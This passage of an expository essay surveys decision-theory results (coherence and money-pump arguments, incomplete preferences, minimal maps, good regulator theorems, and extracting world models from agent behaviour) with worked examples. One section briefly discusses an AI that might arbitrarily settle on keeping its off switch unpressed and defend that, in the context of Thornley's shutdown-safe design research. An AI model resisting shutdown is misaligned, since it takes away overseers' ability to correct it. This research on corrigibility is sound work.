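Wald's theorem, though, assumes that the agent has a numerical loss for every action in every state and cares only about its average loss in each state. Such an agent already follows expected utility where the chances are known, and the theorem adds the prior. The prior isn't unique, since a range of priors yields the same policy, and rescaling the losses in one state shifts that range.

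### The missing axiom

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that none of the results AI safety writers usually cite establishes the mathematical claim in the coherence argument. The representation theorems are not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain only credences, and an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms can still have cyclic or incomplete preferences. Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro, in Thornley's view, overlooks both completeness and continuity in his derivation. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they need assumptions about how an agent handles a sequence of choices, so their conclusions aren't theorems.

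Completeness matters most here, because an agent with a gap in its preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser over those options, and Gustafsson assumes completeness in each of his arguments for the other three axioms.

The money-pump argument for completeness uses three options. Let A be a Fabergé egg, A− the same egg less a dollar, and B a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. It first chooses between taking A and moving on. If it moves on, it chooses between A− and B. It may move on, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and it may then take A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It then has the egg less a dollar when it could have had the egg.

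However, the agent's preferences don't require it to do this. Thornley proposes that such an agent could follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down A, it then chooses B over A−. This avoids the loss without going against any of the agent's preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z, and the policy bars Y because Y is worse than X. The policy would make the agent choose against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than X would never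 have turned X down.

Gustafsson replies that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so the lost egg can't make it irrational to take A−. If so, the mistake must lie in moving on at all, and from this he builds a stronger pump that incomplete preferences force an agent into. His claim about rationality is arguable, but the coherence argument requires that capable agents will in fact ignore what they have turned down, and an agent with a memory has an obvious reason not to.

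A commenter found a flaw in Thornley's original policy. Suppose an agent turns down X for a lottery with better prospects, gets a bad result, and then has the chance to trade it for a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what it has. The policy forbids the trade. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. He also conceded that, after a wide enough variety of choices, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, but he doesn't develop the point.

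### A dispute about a word, and a counterexample

Several commenters objected to Thornley's title, "There are no coherence theorems", because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about coherent agents and so should count as one. Thornley answered that people may use the phrase however they like, but if it covers such theorems, then coherence theorems exist and don't show that incoherent agents pursue dominated strategies. His reply is convincing, because the coherence argument depends on that claim about incoherent agents, whatever we call the theorems.

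Another objection was that decision theory treats agents as black boxes. If an agent picks B after passing up A, it has revealed a preference for B, and its preferences are complete as far as the theory is concerned. Thornley replied that the coherence argument is meant to predict behaviour, and that we can't predict what an agent will count as a loss until we say what its preferences are about. Someone who pays to trade ice cream flavours in a circle has made a loss if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about sequences of trades. Once the options are fixed, we can offer small bonuses and tell from the agent's choices whether it has a gap in its preferences.

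*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) turned the disputed claim into the precise conjecture that, in games with a hidden state, any strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility for some prior and some utility function is dominated. The post then refuted it with a guessing game. Nature picks a whole number. The player can refuse to play and get nothing, or name a number. She loses if she names nature's number and wins if she names any other. She prefers winning to getting nothing, and getting nothing to losing.

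Refusing to play isn't dominated, because every number she could name loses in one state. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility, because any probability distribution over the whole numbers gives some of them a probability as close to zero as we like. However terrible losing is and however small the prize, some number is unlikely enough that naming it has a higher expected utility than refusing.

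The three outcomes are fully ranked, so this counterexample does not depend on Thornley's point about completeness. It uses an infinite set of states and options, which Wald's theorem in the form given above excludes. The post derives the conjecture for single-turn games from the complete class theorem, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One reader objected that refusing a bet at any odds means giving up free money. The author replied that odds presuppose the probabilities that the conjecture was supposed to justify. Real agents face finitely many distinguishable situations, so the counterexample matters less for predictions about them than for the general claim that avoiding domination implies coherence.

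### Agents as committees

An agent's preferences can still have structure without completeness. Nau (2006) showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a convex set of expected utilities represents the preferences instead of a single expected utility. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) obtains a family of utility functions in a setting that extends to quantum mechanics. We can think of such a family as a committee that prefers one option to another only when its members agree.

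Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system can avoid exploitation without being a utility maximiser. His example is an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. No utility function over toppings describes it, but nobody can money-pump it. He suggested modelling such systems, including financial markets, as committees of utility maximisers in which each member has a veto over trades.

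Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee whose members have vetoes misses gains that all of them want. In their example, two members with the same beliefs share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it.

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | sausage | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy | cheese |
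| David | sausage | anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom | cheese |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they have to trade through anchovy to get it, they stay with mushroom. So before trading starts, they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. The committee now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

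The contract is fair only if the two concessions balance, and Wentworth and Lorell use chance to balance them. Suppose John's concession would bring in ten anchovy pizzas on average, and David's concession, once John's is in force, would use up twenty. John then gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one half. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, while some mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, so both members gain. The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If no three options are related this way, a utility function already fits the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell infer that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, and that a designer, evolution or training could complete them instead.

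*Why Not Subagents?* also lists weaknesses in its argument. The committee's members ignore the future while they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and members with different beliefs may not find a contract that suits both. Thornley replied in a comment that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted rule that lets any member veto any trade. He agrees that this rule leads to dominated strategies. Under this rule, an agent that can trade A for B, and then B for A plus a dollar, will refuse the first trade and miss the dollar. But a committee can plan all the trades from mushroom to pepperoni without permanently ranking anchovy.

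### Gaps without losses

Petersen (2023) formalises this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent compares complete plans, keeps those that are acceptable by its current preferences, and picks any of these that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. He proves that this agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had, as long as it knows the structure of its choices and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. With backward induction, the result also holds when chance affects the outcomes. Incomplete preferences therefore don't by themselves lead to dominated strategies.

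Petersen argues that such an agent still has gaps in its preferences after it has made many choices. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. If the agent meets options that it hadn't known about, its past choices can force it to choose a particular one, as Thornley conceded. Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If we sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

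Wentworth still objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. This matters to both of them because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. An agent that arbitrarily settled on keeping its off switch unpressed, and then defended that outcome, would not serve that purpose. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, and that what matters is which options the agent would accept before it chooses.

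The straight-line argument from Wald's theorem helps separate their claims. If a committee has finitely many members and can randomise among finitely many plans, any plan that no alternative dominates, given the members' preferences, also maximises some weighted average of their utilities. An observer who watches a single run can therefore always describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, as Wentworth suspects. But this behavioural reading can fail across separate runs. An agent with a gap in its preferences might take the egg on Monday when the alternative is the album plus a dollar, and take the album on Tuesday when the alternative is the egg plus a dollar. No fixed utility function in which an extra dollar is always an improvement fits both choices, although the agent hasn't pursued a dominated strategy on either day.

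### Coherence as a pressure

Grace defends a weaker version of the coherence argument. She says only that agents that don't maximise expected utility will make worse choices by their own lights in some situations, which may never arise, and that this creates a force towards coherence. Such a force is plausible for circular preferences, at least where an agent often meets people who will trade with it. Its strength depends on how often these situations occur and how much the agent must give up to avoid them. One commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that assigning consistent values to everything takes a lot of effort, so shortcuts may serve an agent better.

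An agent that loses money because its preferences are incomplete can complete them, or it can leave them incomplete and learn a better rule for choosing. Petersen's theorems show that the second remedy also removes the loss, so training that penalises losses need not favour complete preferences.

Completeness could also come from the training data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that developers usually collect human preferences by making people choose between two answers, without letting them say that the answers aren't comparable. According to the paper, these forced choices can make a fully rational person look imperfectly rational, and they make current alignment methods flawed from the start. The claim about alignment methods seems too strong, since repeated choices with small bonuses could still reveal a gap in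 someone's preferences. Still, a model trained on such data might rank everything because its trainers never allowed gaps, and not because gaps put it at a disadvantage.

### What coherence requires inside an agent

Even a repaired coherence argument would constrain only an agent's choices, not how it makes them. Under Wald's theorem, the policy of the workshop's microphone and relay is undominated, although neither device calculates anything. A table listing a response to every possible history of offers could also avoid all Dutch books and money pumps, so the argument gives no reason to favour the algorithmic reading.

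Choosing in sequence does, however, require memory. An agent may be unable to compare the egg with the album, even when either comes with a dollar less. If it turns down the egg and then has to choose between the egg less a dollar and the album less a dollar, it must take the album to avoid a loss. If it had turned down the album instead, it would have to take the egg. The final offer is the same in both cases, so the agent must remember what it refused, and any lookup table that reproduces its behaviour must have separate entries for the two histories.

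An agent that valued the egg well above the album wouldn't need this record. It would never turn down the egg for either of the reduced options, and it would take the egg less a dollar whenever the egg was no longer available. Completing its preferences would therefore save the other agent some memory, which may be a better reason to expect complete preferences in a small agent than the risk of exploitation by a bookmaker. But the record that the other agent needs is a list of refused options, which doesn't have to contain a probability.

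## When the smallest sufficient memory is a Bayesian posterior

An agent that acts some time after making its observations also has to remember evidence, which makes probabilities harder to avoid. Wentworth argues that, under certain conditions, the smallest memory that lets an agent act as well as possible is a Bayesian posterior, or something we can translate into one without loss. By "smallest" he means storing the least information, which is a different measure of simplicity from program length.

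### The minimal map theorem

Wentworth starts by comparing a street map of New York with the thousands of photographs that a mapping company used to draw it. The map leaves out nearly everything in the photographs, but it is just as good for working out whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Metropolitan Museum. A *minimal map* is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. Wentworth proved that for a yes-or-no question q and data X, the minimal map is P(q|X), the posterior probability that the answer is yes.

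The proof measures relevance in bits. If the answer is yes with probability p, the uncertainty about it, or *entropy*, is

$$H(q)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The *mutual information* between q and X is the amount by which learning X reduces this uncertainty on average:

$$I(q;X)=H(q)-H(q\mid X)$$

We first show that the posterior keeps all of this information. Suppose an analyst loses her data and remembers only that the posterior was 0.7. Several data sets might have led to that number, but q has probability 0.7 given any one of them, so it still has probability 0.7 given only that one of them occurred. She is exactly as uncertain about q as she was when she had the data. The same holds for every other value of the posterior, so P(q|X) has the same mutual information with q as X does.

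The second step is to show that every other summary that keeps this information determines the posterior. Let M be any summary computed from X. The *data processing inequality* states that

$$I(q;M)\le I(q;X)$$

because processing data can't create information about q. The two sides are equal only if X reveals nothing more about q to someone who already knows M. So if M has lost nothing relevant,

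$$P(q\mid M)=P(q\mid M,X)=P(q\mid X)$$

The last equality holds because M comes from X and adds no information to it. We can therefore calculate the posterior from M, so M contains at least as much information as the posterior. The smallest summaries contain exactly the posterior, possibly under other labels.

*How to Throw Away Information* explains that, for a variable with more than two values, the whole posterior distribution replaces the single probability. *Minimal Maps, Semi-Decisions, and Neural Representations* gives a shorter proof for yes-or-no questions and then argues that, under some symmetry assumptions, a chain of such summaries has the form of a multi-layer neural network. This argument concerns the form of the equations, so it doesn't establish that the units of a trained network hold posteriors.

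### Two tests and the role of the prior

Suppose the workshop now tests each machine twice, and the errors of the two tests are independent. As before, a fifth of machines are faulty, and each test beeps with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is not.

| Results | Probability of these results | Posterior probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| two beeps | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| one beep, one silence | 0.18 | 0.20 |
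| two silences | 0.65 | 0.003 |

There are four possible records but only three posteriors, because a single beep gives the same posterior whether it comes first or second. The full record has an entropy of 1.46 bits and the posterior has 1.28, yet both carry the same 0.53 bits of information about the fault. The record's extra entropy comes from the order of the results, which is irrelevant to the fault. A smaller memory that registers only whether both tests beeped carries 0.45 bits about the fault, so it loses relevant information.

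One reader of Wentworth's proof objected that P(q|X) also reflects the prior, which doesn't come from the data. Averaging the posterior over all possible data gives back the prior probability of q, and a different prior would have led to a different posterior. The reader compared the prior to the origin of a coordinate system, which is arbitrary but hard to do without. Wentworth agreed and said he had never intended to get rid of priors, because a correct model shouldn't. He had also claimed that his result makes sense of probability without endlessly repeated experiments or agents that have beliefs. When the reader asked whether he still believed this, he said he was no longer sure.

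The objection applies to the posterior's numerical value but matters less for the memory. If half of all machines were faulty, the three posteriors would be 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, but the four records would still fall into the same three groups. The grouping is the same for any prior that gives both conditions of the machine a positive probability, because two records lead to the same posterior exactly when they have the same likelihood ratio. A minimal memory therefore doesn't need to contain the prior, although anyone who wants to calculate a probability from the memory has to supply one.

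### What Conant and Ashby proved

The minimal map theorem describes a memory that keeps all the information relevant to a question, but does not explain why an agent would need one. An older theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, seemed to explain why. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that anything that controls a system both successfully and simply must be a model of it. They inferred that a brain that regulates its owner's survival well must learn by forming models of its environment.

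In Conant and Ashby's proof, an outcome Z depends on the state S of a system and the response R of a regulator. The regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that outcomes are as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Shifting its responses towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make outcomes more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore brings about a single outcome in each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, we can pick one and always use it. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

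The title claims much more than this. Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A function of the system's state can also ignore that state. Suppose the workshop's owner could see whether a machine is faulty. The lowest possible entropy is zero, and she can reach it only by replacing every machine, so that every bill is 30. An owner who does this is an optimal regulator and, by the theorem's definition, a model of the machine, even though she ignores its condition. If she used what she saw, she would pay 6 on average instead of 30.

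Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator the state itself as input, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in practice and that the theorem is of little use for neural networks.

### Repairing the theorem for behaviour

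Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator some data X instead of the state S, and has it maximise expected utility instead of predictability. The best action after seeing x then depends on x only through the posterior P(S|x). If two observations lead to the same posterior, a regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly responds to both in the same way. It therefore acts as if it had calculated the posterior and chosen its action from that alone.

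He left open whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, as Conant and Ashby's does. An agent that maximises expected utility can consider each observation separately, but a regulator that minimises entropy can't, because the outcome can be predictable after each observation and still be unpredictable across all of them.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that the result holds even if chance partly determines the outcome. Suppose the regulator chooses at random between two actions after some observation. Its overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the entropies of its parts, and exceeds that average if the parts differ. Always taking one of the actions is therefore at least as good as choosing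 at random. A similar argument shows that the regulator needs only one action for two observations with the same posterior.

The post explicitly describes this theorem as behavioural, meaning that it concerns which inputs lead to which outputs. Conant and Ashby's theorem and Wentworth's first repair are behavioural too. One commenter objected that a thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and the person who replied conceded that the theorem is a toy model and probably useless for practical control.

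### Repairing the theorem for memory

Wentworth's second repair concerns what the regulator stores. The regulator first sees X and stores some summary M of it. It then sees Y, which determines the decision it faces, and it has to act on M and Y alone. He shows that M must be equivalent to the posterior P(S|X) under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
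2. Information arrives in stages, so the regulator must store something about X until Y arrives.
3. Memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can without making its decisions worse.
4. The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, there is some Y for which the best action differs.

We assume that there is always a single best action, which keeps the proof short. If two observations lead to the same posterior, they have the same best action whatever Y is, so the smallest memory doesn't distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors, the fourth condition guarantees that their best actions differ for some Y, so the memory must distinguish them, just as it must in an agent that responds correctly to every bet. The states of the smallest memory therefore match the posteriors one to one.

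The machine with two tests shows how important the fourth condition is. Running the machine is best when the posterior probability of a fault is below the replacement price divided by 100.

| Results | Posterior | Best action at a price of 30 | Best action at a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two beeps | 0.95 | replace | replace |
| one beep | 0.20 | run | replace |
| no beeps | 0.003 | run | run |

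If the price is always 30, the controller needs only one bit, for whether both tests beeped. With that bit it pays 8.9 on average, the same as a controller that kept the whole record. But if the owner learns only after the tests whether the price is 30 or 10, each row of the table has a different pattern of best actions, so the memory needs three states, one for each posterior. If the price could be anything from 0 to 100, any two posteriors would call for different actions at some price. After ten tests, the controller would then need eleven memory states, though there are 1,024 possible records.

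The prior also affects how many states the decisions require. If the owner starts out thinking that half of all machines are faulty, the best policy at both prices is to replace the machine if it beeps at all and run it if it doesn't. One bit is then enough again, although there are still three posteriors.

The third condition is stricter than it looks, because it never allows the regulator to give up any performance to save memory. Treating one beep like none costs an extra 10 whenever a machine has beeped once and the price is 10. If the two prices are equally likely, this raises the average cost per machine by 0.9. If maintaining a third memory state costs more than that, the better design has only two states and doesn't store the posterior. Real memory uses resources, so we should expect brains and trained networks to merge posteriors when the difference between them rarely matters.

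### Labels instead of probabilities

Even when all four conditions hold, the three memory states can be bare labels. A counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at each beep would serve, along with a table that lists the best action for each count and price. An observer who knows the prior and the tests' error rates can turn a count of k into the odds of a fault:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty}\mid k)}{P(\text{sound}\mid k)}=\frac14\times 9^{\,2k-2}$$

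For k = 2 the odds are 20.25 to 1, which is the posterior of 0.95. The controller never performs this calculation, and neither does the two-line table for a single test. Wentworth notes that his theorem leaves open how the regulator encodes the posterior. The theorem also doesn't restrict how the regulator arrives at its memory state or how it gets from that state to an action.

The theorem therefore supports the informational reading for agents that meet its conditions, but not the algorithmic reading. This is more than the coherence arguments can establish, because here the variety of later tasks makes all the evidence relevant. Defending the algorithmic reading would take a further argument that updating probabilities is easier to build or learn than the alternatives. In the workshop, counting beeps is easier than applying Bayes' rule, but it would stop working if the two tests had different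 error rates.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator in their setting, including those that aren't simple or store nothing for later. To get this generality, they treat a model as something an observer attributes to the regulator.

The agent in this model has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The agent succeeds if there is a non-empty set of acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in internal state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with x. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities.

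A relay is meant to keep the water in a tank between levels 1 and 3. The level rises by one each minute while the relay is on "fill" and falls by one while it is on "drain". A sensor sends one signal when the water reaches level 3, which switches the relay to "drain", and another when it reaches level 1, which switches the relay back to "fill". Starting from level 1 on "fill", the water cycles through levels 1, 2, 3 and 2. At the start of each minute, the level is therefore 1 or 2 if the relay is on "fill", and 2 or 3 if it is on "drain". The observer can interpret the relay as believing that the level is one of the two possible for its current setting.

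Virgo and colleagues require these beliefs to change consistently with the evidence, but they allow the agent to forget. Its new belief must include every possibility that the evidence leaves open, and may include others. The relay satisfies the theorem only because of this allowance. One minute after the signal for level 1, anyone keeping track knows that the level is 2, but the relay is still on "fill", just as it was at level 1. The relay fails the informational reading because it is in the same state after two histories that lead to different posteriors.

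Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers many regulators because it attributes very little to them. Their extreme example is a doorstop, which has a single internal state and so a single belief that never changes. They call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Conant and Ashby concluded from their own theorem that engineers should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues accept that theirs gives engineers no reason to do so.

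*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) defines a model without relying on an observer, as information shared between two programs. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes it possible to describe the world with a shorter program. It regulates well if the record of outcomes is easier to compress with the regulator than without it. Ruffini proves an upper bound on the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the outcomes and a prior that favours short programs. The bound halves for each bit by which the gain in compression exceeds the shared information.

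This doesn't prove that every good regulator contains a model, as the owner who replaces every machine shows. Without her, the bills for a thousand machines would form an irregular sequence that takes about 720 bits to describe, but with her every bill is 30. By Ruffini's standard she regulates very well, yet her whole program is "replace", which shares almost no information with the pattern of faults. His bound makes such a pair of program and faults extremely improbable under his prior, but a real workshop could still work this way.

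### Agents that fall short of the best

Wentworth's theorem requires exact optimality, which few real agents achieve. Two 2026 papers weaken this requirement. Both prove *selection theorems*, which show that any agent performing well under stated conditions must have a certain internal structure. Control theorists have long known that an agent can act optimally on a posterior over hidden states. The newer theorems show what an agent's memory must contain if it performs well, whatever method it uses.

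Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that might be in any of several environments, or "domains", and isn't told which. They do not assume that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose that two domains call for different actions at a point that every good policy reaches in both. Let g be the smallest amount by which the right action beats the wrong one, and let ε be the most by which the agent falls short of the best policy for whichever domain it is in. If the agent is certain to reach the point and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, their bound becomes

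$$D\ge 1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{g}$$

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of memory states. If D is 0, the memory reveals nothing about the domain, and if D is 1, it reveals the domain completely.

We can treat "faulty" and "sound" as two domains and keep the price at 30. When the machine is faulty, the one-bit controller pays 43.3 on average, compared with 30 for an owner who knew about the fault, so ε is 13.3. The right action is better by 70 for a faulty machine and by 30 for a sound one, so g is 30. The theorem then guarantees that D is at least 0.11. D is actually 0.80, the difference between the probability that both tests beep when the machine is faulty (0.81) and when it is sound (0.01). The theorem therefore requires the controller's memory to carry some information about the fault, but not to distinguish every posterior,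 and this controller merges two of them.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent's average performance over many bets about what it will observe. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other side with probability ½ − m. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w loses a fraction of the wins it could have had:

$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

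Suppose two equally common histories both have m = 0.3 but favour opposite sides of the bet. An agent with the same memory after both must pick each side with the same probability after both, so its two values of w add up to 1. Whatever that probability is, the agent loses 37.5 per cent of its achievable wins on average. An agent that loses less must therefore have different memories after the two histories.

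Nayebi stresses that the agent still has no reason to distinguish histories that none of its bets separate. Even-money bets on whether the machine is faulty would force a controller to distinguish two beeps from one, but not one beep from none, because "sound" is the better bet after either one beep or none. The variety of tasks therefore matters as much as in Wentworth's theorem, even though the agent no longer has to be perfect. When the agent can observe the full state of its environment, Nayebi uses its choices among similar bets to estimate how the environment responds to actions.

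## World models recovered from an agent's behaviour

If an agent can't do well without certain information, an observer may be able to recover that information from what the agent does. Several recent theorems show how to do this for a *world model*, a representation that predicts how the environment responds to actions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. They proved that an agent reasonably good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves, and they gave a procedure for extracting this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

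Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. Suppose a machine's state includes its temperature and its vibration, and one of them causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combination of the two, and those probabilities usually fit either direction of causation. But if someone bolts the machine down so that it can't vibrate, the agent can't predict the temperature without knowing which causes which.

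### Turning a first move into a bet

In the 2025 theorem, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent's policy takes the history so far and a goal and returns one action without randomness.

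The simplest goals are to be in one of a given set of states now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain these together in a fixed order, or let the agent choose between several chains. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. An agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve.

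Suppose a robot orders machines for a workshop. Each machine is faulty with probability 0.2, and the robot can see at once whether it is. We give the robot the goal of either pressing a green button and then receiving at most k faulty machines in ten orders, or pressing a red button and then receiving more than k. It has to press a button before it orders anything, and it can't influence how many machines are faulty, so its choice of button is a bet on whether there will be more than k.

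| k | Chance of at most k faulty | Chance of more than k faulty | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.893 | red |
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.624 | red |
| 2 | 0.678 | 0.322 | green |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.121 | green |

If we raise k one step at a time, a perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 2, the median number of faulty machines. The median is always within one of the mean, 10P, so we can estimate P as 2/10, or 0.2. Any fault rate between about 0.16 and 0.26 would have produced the same switch, so a more precise estimate needs more orders. Like the wheel in Savage's method, the repeated orders provide a scale for measuring an unknown probability.

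A robot that bets badly makes the estimate less accurate. With a failure rate of 0.4, it needs only 60 per cent of the best possible chance of success. At k = 1, the green button gives it a chance of 0.376, which is just over 60 per cent of the best possible chance, 0.624. The robot may therefore switch at k = 1, and we would then estimate the fault rate at 0.1.

### How accurate the recovered model is

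Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate, written P̂, satisfies

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A bet on N orders has depth 2N + 1, because the button is one sub-goal and each order adds two, one for placing it and one for its result. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 (25 orders) and at most 0.033 at depth 501 (250 orders). Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate, since an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 501 still reveals P to within 0.1.

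The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51 can be as large as 0.021, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn some unlikely transitions. Such an agent could therefore meet their standard of competence while ignoring a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all goals about only the next state puts no limits on any transition probability. Their proof considers environments in which every action has the same effects. If all suppliers send faulty machines at the same rate, a robot whose goal is to get a working machine next does equally well ordering from any of them, whatever that rate is. If it picks one supplier over another, we learn only that the first is at least as reliable, and either rate could still be anything from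 0 to 1.

### An experiment with model-based agents

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. The agents learned from sequences of random moves between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each of eleven lengths. The researchers then gave them simplified either-or goals of various depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The mean errors included these:

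| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

However much experience they had, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition on worst-case performance. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well from agents whose average failure rate was low.

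However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates, which the extraction procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model from an agent designed to have one, but not that an agent designed without a world model would acquire one.

The size of the errors fits this interpretation. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over the 100 combinations of state and action, the agent tries each combination 100 times. A frequency based on 100 tries differs from a true probability of 0.2 by about 0.03 on average, which would account for nearly all of the remaining error. The procedure probably recovered the agents' own estimates, including their mistakes. Richens and colleagues also show theoretically that if an agent performs well by the standards of its own model,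 the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is right.

### Agents that randomise or can't see their state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer now looks for the threshold at which the agent's more probable first move changes. After N tries, the error is at most

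$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is 0.19 after 25 tries and 0.046 after 250, so randomising makes the agent's world model somewhat harder to recover from its behaviour.

The bound requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that chooses its button by tossing a coin has a 0.5 chance of success at every threshold, because the number of faulty machines is either at most k or more than k. The best possible chance is never above 1, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, even though it knows nothing about faulty machines. The claim that even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate world model therefore depends on the assumption that the agent can't randomise.

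Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. For example, we can ask the robot to bet on either one faulty machine or a run of sound ones. At a fault rate of 0.2, the chance of seven sound machines in a row is 0.21, and the chance of eight is 0.17. A perfect robot therefore bets on the faulty machine when the alternative is a run of eight, but not when it is a run of seven. These two choices show that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

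Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the bound for randomising agents also holds when the agent can't tell which state it is in. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the required state and try the required action. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it has to work out which of the two outcomes is more likely. It may achieve a goal without realising it.

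This result applies only if the goals refer to the environment's true states. If they refer to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking longer.

### Recovering beliefs from average performance

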